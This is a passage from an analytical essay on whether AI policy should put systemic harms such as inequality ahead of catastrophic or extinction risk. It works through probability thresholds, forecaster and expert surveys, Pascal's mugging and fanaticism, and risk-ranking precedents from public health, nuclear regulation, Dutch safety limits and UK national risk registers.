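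| Size of the catastrophe | Threshold if both are equally tractable | Threshold if systemic harms are ten times as tractable |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion deaths (extinction) | 0.125% | 1.25% |
| 800 million deaths | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| 20 million deaths | 50% | Systemic harms first at any probability |
| 1 million deaths | Systemic harms first at any probability | Systemic harms first at any probability |

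For a catastrophe that kills 1 million people, the formula gives a threshold of 1,000%. No probability can exceed 100%, so systemic harms come first even if the catastrophe is certain, unless the money would prevent more than ten times as large a share of the catastrophe's harm as of the systemic harms. The claim that inequality matters more than "catastrophic risk" may therefore be nearly certain or very hard to defend, depending on the size of catastrophe the speaker has in mind.

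Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone asking whether it matters if officials believe the risk is 1% or 0.01%, since both seem low. At equal tractability, preventing extinction would come first at 1%, and reducing systemic harms would come first at 0.01%. They also mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself an optimist about AI because her p(doom) was only 15%. They write that this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which implies a figure of about 0.015%, well below the 0.125% threshold. That remark is about the meaning of a word and isn't their estimate of the risk, but it shows how low an optimist's estimate might have to be.

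Showing that extinction is unlikely wouldn't be enough to justify the ranking. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal note that a 2025 RAND study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, although such a war might kill hundreds of millions of people or even billions. If it killed 500 million, the threshold at equal tractability would be 2%. Dangers can also add up. A 0.1% chance of extinction and a separate 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million are each below their own thresholds, but together they cause 8 million + 4 million = 12 million expected deaths, more than the 10 million from systemic harms. If the same money could reduce both dangers, for instance by paying for better oversight of AI companies, preventing catastrophe would come first.

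The threshold also depends on values and on disputed facts about systemic harms. Counting Bostrom's 10^16 future lives would lower the threshold for extinction to about one in a billion. Treating the systemic loss as equivalent to 100 million deaths would raise the threshold to 1.25%, even at equal tractability. If remote work turns out to explain most of the hiring gap, AI's share of the loss is smaller and the threshold falls. Nobody has a well-grounded estimate of L_s either, so the ranking would still involve guesswork even if it didn't rely on a probability of catastrophe.

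### What forecasters estimate

The most careful attempt to forecast extinction was probably the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how experts on particular risks and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, discussed the questions for months and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, a quarter of superforecasters said 1% or more, and the lowest quarter were close to zero.

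Even the median superforecaster's estimate is above the 0.125% threshold. If systemic harms are ten times as tractable, the threshold rises to 1.25%, which lies between the superforecasters' median and the specialists', so the ranking depends on which group one believes. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more, if anyone, because research has found that they usually forecast better than specialists. They think even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates. But the forecasts run to 2100, so the systemic loss must be counted over the same period, and an estimate equivalent to 10 million deaths may then be too low.

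Surveys of researchers give higher figures. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. These figures cover disempowerment as well as extinction. About one in seven of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part in the survey, and they may have been more worried than those who didn't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined the invitation because many of the questions took the perspective of people who already fear an existential threat.

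Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of around 50% to a similar question. Grey and Segerie list estimates from prominent people, the highest being 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warn that some of these people mean extinction while others mean a permanent loss of power.

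Newer forecasts cover a smaller catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel surveyed in May and June estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The estimates depended on how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

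| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A consistent forecaster can't give extinction a higher probability than these figures. If a catastrophe would kill 800 million people and both kinds of harm are equally tractable, the threshold is 1.25%. If the invented figure of 10 million deaths' worth of systemic harm covers the years to 2050, the probability of catastrophe is just below the threshold in the slow scenario and well above it in the rapid one. A government could reasonably reach either ranking from the same panel's estimates, depending on which scenario it expects.

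A commenter on the 2024 essay raised a problem with all such figures. In the formula, *p* is the chance of catastrophe without the extra spending. For an asteroid, that is the chance that it hits Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies make their products controllable as part of ordinary business, so it's unclear which precautions a forecaster should assume, and two people who both estimate 3% may be assuming different ones.

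### The Delphi study

Experts rarely judge systemic and catastrophic risks on the same scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to have them do so through a *Delphi* study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

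The study covered 24 risks, and each expert judged the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as usual, and again assuming that both make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. These five risks had the highest average severity.

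| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as races to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

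Five risks still had an estimated probability of catastrophe above 10% with pragmatic efforts. Two were dangerous capabilities and weapons, as people who worry most about catastrophe would expect. The others were centralization of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The statistical uncertainty is also large, with 95% intervals of about 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and 12% to 25% for centralization of power. These figures don't show that experts put either systemic harms or catastrophic misuse and misalignment clearly ahead of the other.

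The threshold behind the 21.5% is far lower than extinction. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm of similar scale, such as authoritarian lock-in. Taken literally, equating $100 billion with a million deaths values a life at $100,000, far less than rich countries' governments usually assume. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the standards may not match, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

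An expert who feared that AI would cost the economy $150 billion and one who feared an engineered plague could both have chosen "catastrophic". Experts gave each of the 24 risks, including toxic content and models whose decisions nobody can explain, more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic efforts to reduce them. They probably didn't mean that each risk has a better than one-in-20 chance of killing a million people by 2030. Many presumably had money or damage to institutions in mind.

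Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel suggest that the figures may also be too high. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. That implies a chance of roughly 15% by 2031 for any such event. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% to a single risk, with a far higher bar for deaths. Saeri and colleagues say that their experts aren't trained forecasters and may worry more than others in the field, partly because some volunteered and all rated risks in their own specialities. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask them how tractable each risk is, so the list ranks risks by size but doesn't show where money would do the most good.

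### Defending the ranking without a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking applies only if AI is normal technology, so it doesn't require an estimate of how likely that future is. But it does require catastrophe to be unlikely in that future. The panel's median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would help kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 even in the slow scenario, which is, if anything, milder than the advanced but controllable AI that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They distrust that number, but to keep their ranking they need reasons to think the true probability is lower, such as their argument that people will remain in control.

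A government that wants to act on the ranking also needs to know how likely AI is to be normal. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction has a 10% chance if AI isn't normal and no chance if it is. To keep the total chance of extinction below 0.125%, the chance that AI isn't normal must be below 1.25%. Few people could be that confident in a prediction about decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor claim only to describe the median outcome.

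They respond to uncertainty by preferring robust policies, which stay helpful, or at least harmless, if key assumptions turn out to be wrong. Some of these are "no regret" policies, such as protecting whistleblowers, which help whatever AI turns out to be like. A government can adopt them without estimating *p*, and this may be the best practical advice in the debate. But it does not defend the ranking. If there isn't enough money for every no-regret policy, someone still has to decide whether early warning of AI attacks comes before support for local newspapers, and that decision again depends on whether *p* is above the threshold.

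Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend some policies that aren't robust by this standard. They would cautiously promote competition and openly released models, though they admit that these might make a superintelligent system harder to control. That advice makes sense only if they think such a system is unlikely enough for the benefits to outweigh the danger, which implies an upper bound on *p*. Englander suggested that policies should be helpful on balance whether the risk is high or negligible, a test that openly released models might not pass.

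Another possible defence appeals to justification. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, on the grounds that a state owes its citizens an explanation when it limits their freedom. A company that wants to release an open model could fairly ask why it must give up that right because of a forecaster's hunch. This is a serious objection to some restrictions, and it doesn't depend on *p* being low, since it would apply even if the hunch were right.

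This argument doesn't support the ranking as a whole, because governments can spend money on preventing catastrophe without restricting what anyone does with AI. Some remedies for systemic harms also restrict freedom on the basis of contested beliefs. A law against using chatbots for entry-level work, for instance, would rest on the belief that AI, and not remote work, is keeping beginners out of jobs. People who would die in a catastrophe could also ask the state to justify letting a company expose them to that risk. The ranking then still implies a weak upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, because the stronger the evidence of danger, the less reasonable it is to reject the belief behind a restriction. For example, nobody could reasonably object to evacuating a city if astronomers were 90% sure that an asteroid would hit it.

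People who think any single number is too precise can use *imprecise probabilities*, which represent uncertainty as a range. On a natural rule, systemic harms come first if the whole range is below the threshold, catastrophe comes first if the whole range is above it, and neither has priority if the threshold falls inside the range. The middle half of each group's forecasts in the 2022 tournament can serve as a rough example of such a range. At a threshold of 0.125%, extinction comes first on the experts' range (0.25% to 12%), while neither has priority on the superforecasters' range (almost zero to 1%). At 1.25%, neither has priority on the experts' range, and systemic harms come first on the superforecasters' range.

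It matters whether someone summarises such uncertainty by its average or its typical value. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. But he warned that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, since a few alarming possibilities can dominate the average. Suppose ten models of the risk are equally plausible, and nine give a probability of 0.01% and one gives 10%. Most are far below the 0.125% threshold, but their average is about 1%, eight times the threshold. Someone who compares expected losses has to use the average. The typical value would be a better guide only if research could identify the right model before the government had to spend the money, which is a reason to fund that research first.

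Even with imprecise probabilities, ranking systemic harms first requires the upper end of the probability range to be below the threshold. Someone who won't give an upper end has a range that runs to 100%. They could still rank systemic harms above a catastrophe that kills a million people, because on the figures in the table that order holds at any probability, but they couldn't rank systemic harms above extinction.

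## Whether small chances of catastrophe may be set aside

Someone who can't put an upper limit on the probability of extinction might instead reject the expected-value calculation that makes a limit necessary. It multiplies a small chance by an enormous loss, and philosophers have shown that such calculations can justify almost anything. If people may ignore small enough chances altogether, perhaps a government could put systemic harms first without knowing how likely extinction is.

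### Pascal's wallet

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and tries to talk the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. The mugger promises to return the next day with 2,000 times its contents. Pascal replies that the more the mugger promises, the less he believes him. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can give Pascal any finite number of extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion (10^16) chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days, so the expected gain is 10^18 / 10^16 = 100 happy days. The wallet is worth only one happy day to Pascal, so he hands it over.

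Pascal has conceded a fixed chance that the mugger can keep any promise, so the mugger only has to promise more. Pascal's doubts would protect him if they grew as fast as the promises. He can't easily call the chance zero, either. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022), an Oxford doctoral thesis, explains that on the standard account of learning from evidence, someone who gives a claim zero probability can never come to believe it, so Pascal would not believe the mugger even after a tour of the magic realm.

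*Fanaticism* is letting a tiny chance of an enormous outcome outweigh any sure, ordinary good. Some people suspect that the catastrophe-first view is fanatical, and Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) makes the connection explicit. In it, a stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is preparing a deadly disease. The brewery that makes the pub's ale also develops vaccines, but it needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so buying the stranger a pint might save humanity. Bostrom's argument that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives has a similar structure, though there is better evidence for the danger.

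### Ways to refuse the mugger

The oldest solution is to treat very small chances as zero, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. Later writers proposed different cutoffs. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because he thought reasonable people ignore it. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day. The philosopher Bradley Monton uses about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row, and thinks that others may reasonably choose differently. Nicholas Smith holds that people are allowed to ignore tiny chances but don't have to.

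Monton argues that a human life is too short for long shots to average out. Smith argues that nobody can calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so a rule that lets people ignore impossible outcomes must also let them ignore nearly impossible ones. Hayden Wilkinson answers both in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He replies to Smith that if a rule must tolerate a small error, so must the looser rule this produces, and repeating the step could let people ignore everything. He grants that Monton's point has some force for choices about one's own life, but argues that how well the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, and that across all of them even long shots eventually succeed.

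Another solution is to put a ceiling on value, so that additional happy lives add less and less and the total never passes some limit. If no outcome can be worth more than a billion happy days, then a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of the best outcome the mugger can promise is worth at most a ten-millionth of a happy day, which is too little to justify Pascal handing over his wallet.

### What refusing costs

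Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that both solutions have serious drawbacks. For example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks excellent. After 50,000 of them, she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and she dies that night.

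Anyone who accepts every swap must accept the whole series, unless they deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The alternative is to refuse at least one swap, however large the prize and however slight the extra risk. Both cut-offs and ceilings involve such a refusal, which Beckstead and Thomas call *timidity*.

Ignoring chances below a fixed threshold can produce bizarre choices near the threshold. Suppose a government ignores chances below 1 in 100,000 and can afford one of two programmes. The first has a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of saving one person. The second has a 0.9 in 100,000 chance of saving 8 billion. The first programme's expected benefit is 0.000011 lives and the second's is 72,000 lives, yet the government must choose the first.

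The same risk can also fall above or below a cut-off depending on the period considered. Buffon's 56-year-old ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying today, but at that daily rate his chance of dying within a year is about 3.6%, which few people would call negligible. Kosonen raises this problem for extinction. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above Buffon's cut-off. Spread evenly over the century's 876,600 hours, it is about 1 in 877 million per hour, so someone who considered each hour separately would ignore the risk every time.

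A more careful version of the rule avoids this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, so the result doesn't depend on how finely the century is divided. But Kosonen argues that extinction isn't at an extreme end, because there is a real chance of worse futures, in which suffering outweighs everything good. If she is right, this version would not let anyone ignore extinction, even if it were very unlikely. Under this version, the government would also still choose to save one person, because the two programmes still fall on opposite sides of the line.

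If value has a ceiling, how much good an action does depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling, which may depend on things nobody can affect. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if wonderful civilisations flourished in remote galaxies long ago, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might add almost no value. This is a problem for anyone who wants a ceiling in order to prioritise inequality.

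Wilkinson similarly finds that, on some modest assumptions about risk, a person who rejects fanaticism must sometimes prefer a long shot while she is unsure how well life went in the Bronze Age Indus Valley. She must do so even though she knows she would stop preferring it whatever archaeologists discovered. He concludes that fanaticism is the lesser evil and accepts its implications, including that it is better to spend $2,000 on research with a 1 in 10^100 chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives than to save one person from malaria for certain.

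In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2023) recommends a position between the two. He thinks people who dislike fanaticism should allow that someone may have no settled preference between the long shot and the sure good. This seems more reasonable than either extreme, but it gives little help with ranking the options, because it lets people rank neither first.

### The whole risk and one person's share

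A person can apply a cut-off to the total chance of a catastrophe or to the difference one action makes to it. The table compares the three cut-offs with a 1% chance of extinction and two efforts to reduce extinction risk.

| Cut-off | 1% chance of extinction | Programme that lowers the chance by 1 in 100,000 | Gift that lowers it by 1 in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
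| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | Counts | Counts | Ignored |
| Monton, about 1 in 2 quadrillion | Counts | Counts | Counts |

The 1% chance is 100 times Buffon's cut-off of 0.01%, the highest of the three, and the median superforecaster's 0.38% is 38 times that cut-off. Even the 0.015% implied by Narayanan and Kapoor's remark about Lina Khan is slightly above it. By contrast, Kosonen cites an estimate of 1 in 15 billion for the chance that a large asteroid causes extinction in the next hundred years, which both Buffon and Condorcet would treat as zero.

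The feeling that a 1% chance is too small to bother with is unreliable. Wilkinson cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another study, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

The figures for the two efforts come from Kosonen's deliberately cautious assumptions, as reported in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of her work. If AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction within a century and $1 billion of safety work would remove 1% of that risk, that work lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. If smaller sums work in proportion, a $10,000 gift lowers it by 1 in 10 billion. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore the gift. Monton's cut-off is so low that he could ignore only gifts of less than five cents.

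So an opponent of fanaticism who uses one of the higher cut-offs has a real argument against the $10,000 gift, and the same argument might apply to a minor law that lowers the risk by a similar amount. But this repeats the mistake of judging safety measures one at a time. If everyone considers only their own share of the reduction, nobody acts. Kosonen's example is an asteroid heading for Earth and a large set of cheap defences, each of which will probably fail. Using invented numbers, suppose there are 100,000 interceptors, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. If people launch them all, the chance that every one misses is (1 − 1/20,000)^100,000, or about 0.7%. Yet each interceptor's chance of success is below Buffon's cut-off, so a person who applied the cut-off to each launch would launch none and face an almost certain impact.

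Kosonen answers by asking whether the group has a real chance of making a difference. A commenter on the *Summary* objected that a donor controls only whether she herself gives, so it isn't clear why the combined effect of everyone's choices should count in hers, at least if she cares only about how well people's lives go. This objection is serious for a private donor, but it hardly affects a government that can order all 100,000 launches.

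Even for the donor, ignoring each small share would be inconsistent with how people judge other collective efforts. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks to voting, where one ballot almost never decides the result, yet few people consider voting a Pascal's mugging. Many efforts against systemic harms also have only a small chance of making a difference. A $10,000 gift to a campaign for a law against AI monopolies may have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the result. A donor who ignored such small chances would have to give up that campaign too, and spend the money on something with a fairly certain effect, such as retraining a few clerks.

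### Tiny, unknown or inflated

People who compare warnings about AI to Pascal's mugging may be making any of three complaints. One is that the probability of catastrophe is tiny. If that were true, and if ignoring risks below some probability were justified, it would be a reason to ignore the danger. But critics have to show that the probability is tiny, and comparing Hinton or Hubinger to a man who claims magical powers doesn't show that.

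Another complaint, and the main one Narayanan and Kapoor make, is that nobody knows the probability. An unknown chance isn't necessarily tiny, and not knowing it makes a cut-off harder to use, because people have to know which side of the cut-off the risk is on. Wilkinson notes that when people have only a range of probabilities, options close to a cut-off may be impossible to rank. If the range for extinction runs from almost zero to 1%, it includes Buffon's cut-off, so the rule doesn't settle whether to ignore the risk.

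The remaining objection is that warnings of extinction rely on counting vast numbers of people who may never exist. This is a reasonable objection to Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives. Tarsney (2022) modelled how the effects of present actions become harder to predict further into the future. He found that, on some plausible assumptions, the case for putting the far future first depends heavily on minuscule chances of astronomically large benefits.

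But the complaint doesn't affect the argument based on people now alive when the whole 1% is at stake. It has more effect on the $10,000 gift. Lowering the risk by 1 in 10 billion saves an expected 0.8 lives among the 8 billion people now alive, while the same sum given to a malaria charity saves about 2.5 lives, according to the *Summary*. On these figures, a donor who counts only people now alive should choose the malaria charity, even without a rule against acting on small chances. If later generations count, Kosonen calculates that humanity would have to last only another 265 years for safety work to do better, so the argument based on future people doesn't need trillions of them either.

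A ceiling on value can limit how much future people count without ignoring them. Suppose, crudely, that no loss can be worse than 80 billion deaths, ten times the present population. If systemic harms are again as bad as 10 million deaths and both dangers are equally tractable, preventing extinction comes first once the chance of extinction exceeds 10 million / 80 billion, or 0.0125%. With Bostrom's figure and no ceiling, the threshold was about one in a billion. The ceiling therefore keeps systemic harms first when extinction is very unlikely, but not at the probabilities that the median superforecaster and the median AI expert gave.

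Opposition to fanaticism gives the ranking limited support, because most of the ranking's supporters don't need it. If we count only people now alive and use the same invented figures, systemic harms already come first when the chance of extinction is below 0.125%. Buffon's cut-off for ignoring a risk is 0.01%, so anyone who can show that the chance of extinction is below it has already shown that systemic harms come first by ordinary multiplication. The cut-off changes the order only for people who also count a very large number of future lives, and they still have to show that the chance of extinction is below 0.01%.

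## How public health and disaster policy rank rare and frequent hazards

Governments were choosing between rare disasters and everyday harms long before AI, usually without first deciding how unlikely a disaster must be before they can ignore it. Health ministries fund both cancer wards and vaccine stockpiles, and energy regulators have to weigh reactor accidents against coal smoke. These choices show how the same trade-off is made with better data, though they don't settle how to rank AI's harms.

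### Disease burden

Health planners compare illnesses using the *disability-adjusted life year* (DALY), which represents one lost year of healthy life. A disease's total is the years people lose by dying early plus the years they live with the illness, with each year of illness weighted by its severity. In an invented example, a heart attack kills a woman who would have lived another 25 years, and a man has back pain, weighted at 0.1, for ten years. Her death counts as 25 DALYs and his back pain as 10 × 0.1 = 1 DALY.

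The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) became the basis of the Global Burden of Disease study in the 1990s, partly because death counts missed conditions that disable people without killing them. The study estimated that low back pain accounted for about 64 million DALYs worldwide in 2019. People who put systemic AI harms first similarly argue that a moderate loss for hundreds of millions of people can add up to more than a dramatic loss for a few.

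But the study counts only the harm that occurred in a particular year, so its 2019 figures included nothing for a future pandemic. In 2021, COVID-19 caused about 212 million DALYs, more than heart disease or any other cause. The World Health Organization estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. In early 2022, the International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to lose about $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024.

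The main problem was the use of last year's losses to predict next year's, more than the choice of unit. In *Pandemic Risk: How Large Are the Expected Losses?* (2018), the economists Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers averaged the deaths from influenza pandemics of all sizes over time and estimated about 720,000 deaths a year, roughly half as many as die on the world's roads. By that average, pandemics counted as a leading cause of death every year, including years without one.

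However, a high rank doesn't guarantee preparation. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) notes that officials had long rated a pandemic among the most serious risks, but until 2023 the published scenario was an illness like influenza. In the foreword, the minister Pat McFadden admits that the country "was not as prepared as it should have been".

### Coal and nuclear power

Electricity generation offers a precedent for ranking routine harms above rare disasters. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths, mostly through air pollution, per terawatt-hour of electricity, which is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year. Her estimate for nuclear power is about 0.03 deaths, including those from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

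Chernobyl's disputed death toll hardly affects the comparison between coal and nuclear power. Reactors have produced very roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours in total. If Chernobyl eventually killed 60,000 people, one of the higher estimates, it would add 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, and coal would still be about 40 times as deadly.

Regulators have given reactor accidents far more weight than coal smoke. Under goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, or to their risk of dying of cancer. The rules for coal smoke have allowed far more deaths. The 2019 paper *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* estimated that replacing nuclear power largely with fossil fuels led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution.

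This may be the best precedent for ranking systemic harms first, because fear of a rare disaster led a government to accept a frequent and less visible harm. The two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic ones, draw a similar lesson for AI. They expect new risks to resemble old ones more than people admit, and to require less sweeping measures.

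Nuclear power's low death toll came under strict rules, so it can't show how many people would have died under lax ones. The worst reactor accidents also have a limited reach. Even 60,000 deaths is far below the toll feared by people who warn of an AI catastrophe, and the comparison with coal would look very different if one accident could kill 800 million people.

### Limits by number killed

Some safety rules treat one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths. The Dutch government developed a well-known example for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas. It later extended the rule to all sites with major chemical hazards, as Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues explain in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*. For each site, the yearly chance of an accident that kills *n* or more people should not exceed

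0.001 / *n*².

The table compares this limit with a *risk-neutral* one, which allows the same chance of an accident with ten deaths but gives every death equal weight.

| Deaths in one accident | Dutch limit, chance per year | Expected deaths per year at the Dutch limit | Risk-neutral limit, chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 | 1 in 1 million |
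| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 | 1 in 10 million |

An accident that kills 100 people has to be 100 times rarer than one that kills ten, so 100 deaths in one accident count as much as 1,000 deaths in accidents that kill ten each. TU Delft's engineering textbook *Safety Standards* attributes this to the public's aversion to large losses, since people may react differently to 1,000 deaths in one explosion than to 1,000 separate traffic deaths.

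If we applied the same weighting to AI, catastrophe would almost always come first. Suppose again that systemic harms are as bad as 10 million separate deaths and that both dangers are equally tractable. If we square the 8 billion deaths from extinction, catastrophe ranks first whenever the probability of extinction is above about one in 6 trillion, rather than 0.125%. Few people would accept such a low threshold. The rule expresses a preference about accidents that kill tens or hundreds of people, and it may not hold for much larger ones.

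Governments don't apply such preferences consistently either. According to the consultancy Risktec's *Societal risk criteria*, regulators' limits vary by a factor of more than 100 between countries, and the Dutch limit is so restrictive that its merits are questionable. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found that the Dutch government gave extra weight to large accidents at factories but counted every death equally when it compared the costs and benefits of flood defences. Jonkman and colleagues applied the formula from the factory rule to flood risks. For IJsselmonde, a densely populated area near Rotterdam, they found a constant of about 150, which is about 150,000 times the factory limit of 0.001. Some of the gap is reasonable, because one flood defence protects a whole region and is expensive to rebuild. But the gap also suggests that societies tolerate a disaster more easily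 when no company caused it.

Authorities could exceed the factory rule's limit if they gave reasons. According to *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, by the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, the country's new Environment Act, in force since 2024, replaces this test with zones around each site where people could be exposed to fire, explosion or toxic gas. Officials still have to weigh the danger to groups, but Omgevingsweb, a Dutch website on environmental law, describes the new method as less technical.

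The Dutch limit on each individual's risk is stricter in law and remains in force. For new homes and schools near a hazardous site, the chance that an accident at the site would kill someone who never left the home or school must be at most one in a million per year. The median superforecaster estimated a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, that is about 1 in 20,000 per year, or about 50 times the limit, without any extra weight for large disasters.

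Comparing AI with a chemical plant isn't quite fair, since the plant's neighbours may get nothing from it, whereas most people could benefit from AI. A TU Delft textbook reports that people accept much higher risks when they choose them or benefit from them, up to about 1 in 100 per year for mountain climbing. It suggests a limit of 1 in 100,000 for flooding, which people don't choose but which comes with living in a prosperous delta. The superforecasters' figure is five times as high as that limit, but it is a judgement, while the Dutch limits apply to engineers' calculations.

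### Two lists of national risks

The British government lists acute and chronic risks separately. Acute risks are events that may require an emergency response, such as floods or terrorist attacks. Chronic risks, such as climate change, gradually damage the economy, national security or people's way of life. Both were in the same register until 2020. The 2025 register covers 89 acute risks and scores each from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, based on a "reasonable worst-case scenario" that excludes highly unlikely extremes.

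The register's top score for deaths covers anything above 1,000. A disaster that kills 1,001 people and one that kills a million therefore get the same score, although they may differ on other measures, such as economic damage. The Dutch factory rule treats the larger disaster as about a million times worse. The shared score hardly matters for emergency planning, because officials need to prepare for both disasters, but it means the register can't show how much worse extinction would be than a severe accident.

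The division also affects how the register treats pollution. The 2025 edition rates the impact of a civil nuclear accident as catastrophic and that of an episode of poor air quality as moderate. But the air-quality entry covers only a short emergency. Long-term air pollution, which British health officials have linked to between 29,000 and 43,000 deaths a year, belongs on the chronic list.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks. It uses scenarios and workshops because the usual probability estimates work less well for risks that are "systemic and enduring". As a result, the analysis and the government's list of acute risks share no scale on which to compare a pandemic with rising inequality.

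The 2025 register mentions AI only in its short passage on chronic risks, with misinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples. The AI chapter in the UK government's analysis covers biased decisions, job losses, the market power of a few large companies, and the possibility that lower employment will reduce tax revenue. It also covers misuse, including the design of biological weapons, but describes no scenario in which people lose control of AI.

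In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the science and technology department has its own AI risk register, which includes them (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The next national register appeared in July, and the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still classed AI as a chronic risk. But departments must now show how chronic risks such as AI could make emergencies worse. The new edition also adds a "digital resilience failure", based on the CrowdStrike outage, and cyberattacks on water, data and police systems, according to Defence Online (2026).

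The two public documents classify risks by how they unfold and who responds to them, not by how much they matter. Most of the AI risks they cover are systemic, but that doesn't show official support for ranking systemic harms first. A sudden loss of control would fit the definition of an acute risk better than that of a chronic one. Officials may have left it out of the public register because they think it unlikely, or only because they have assigned it to another department.

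Hazards on separate lists usually have separate budgets. Defence Online reports that the government has committed around £1 billion to health protection under a new pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion to a network of biosecurity centres. The Treasury can divide money between departments without measuring pandemics and unemployment on a common scale. Jongejan warns that even when departments calculate costs and benefits, the results are often hard to compare because their assumptions differ widely.

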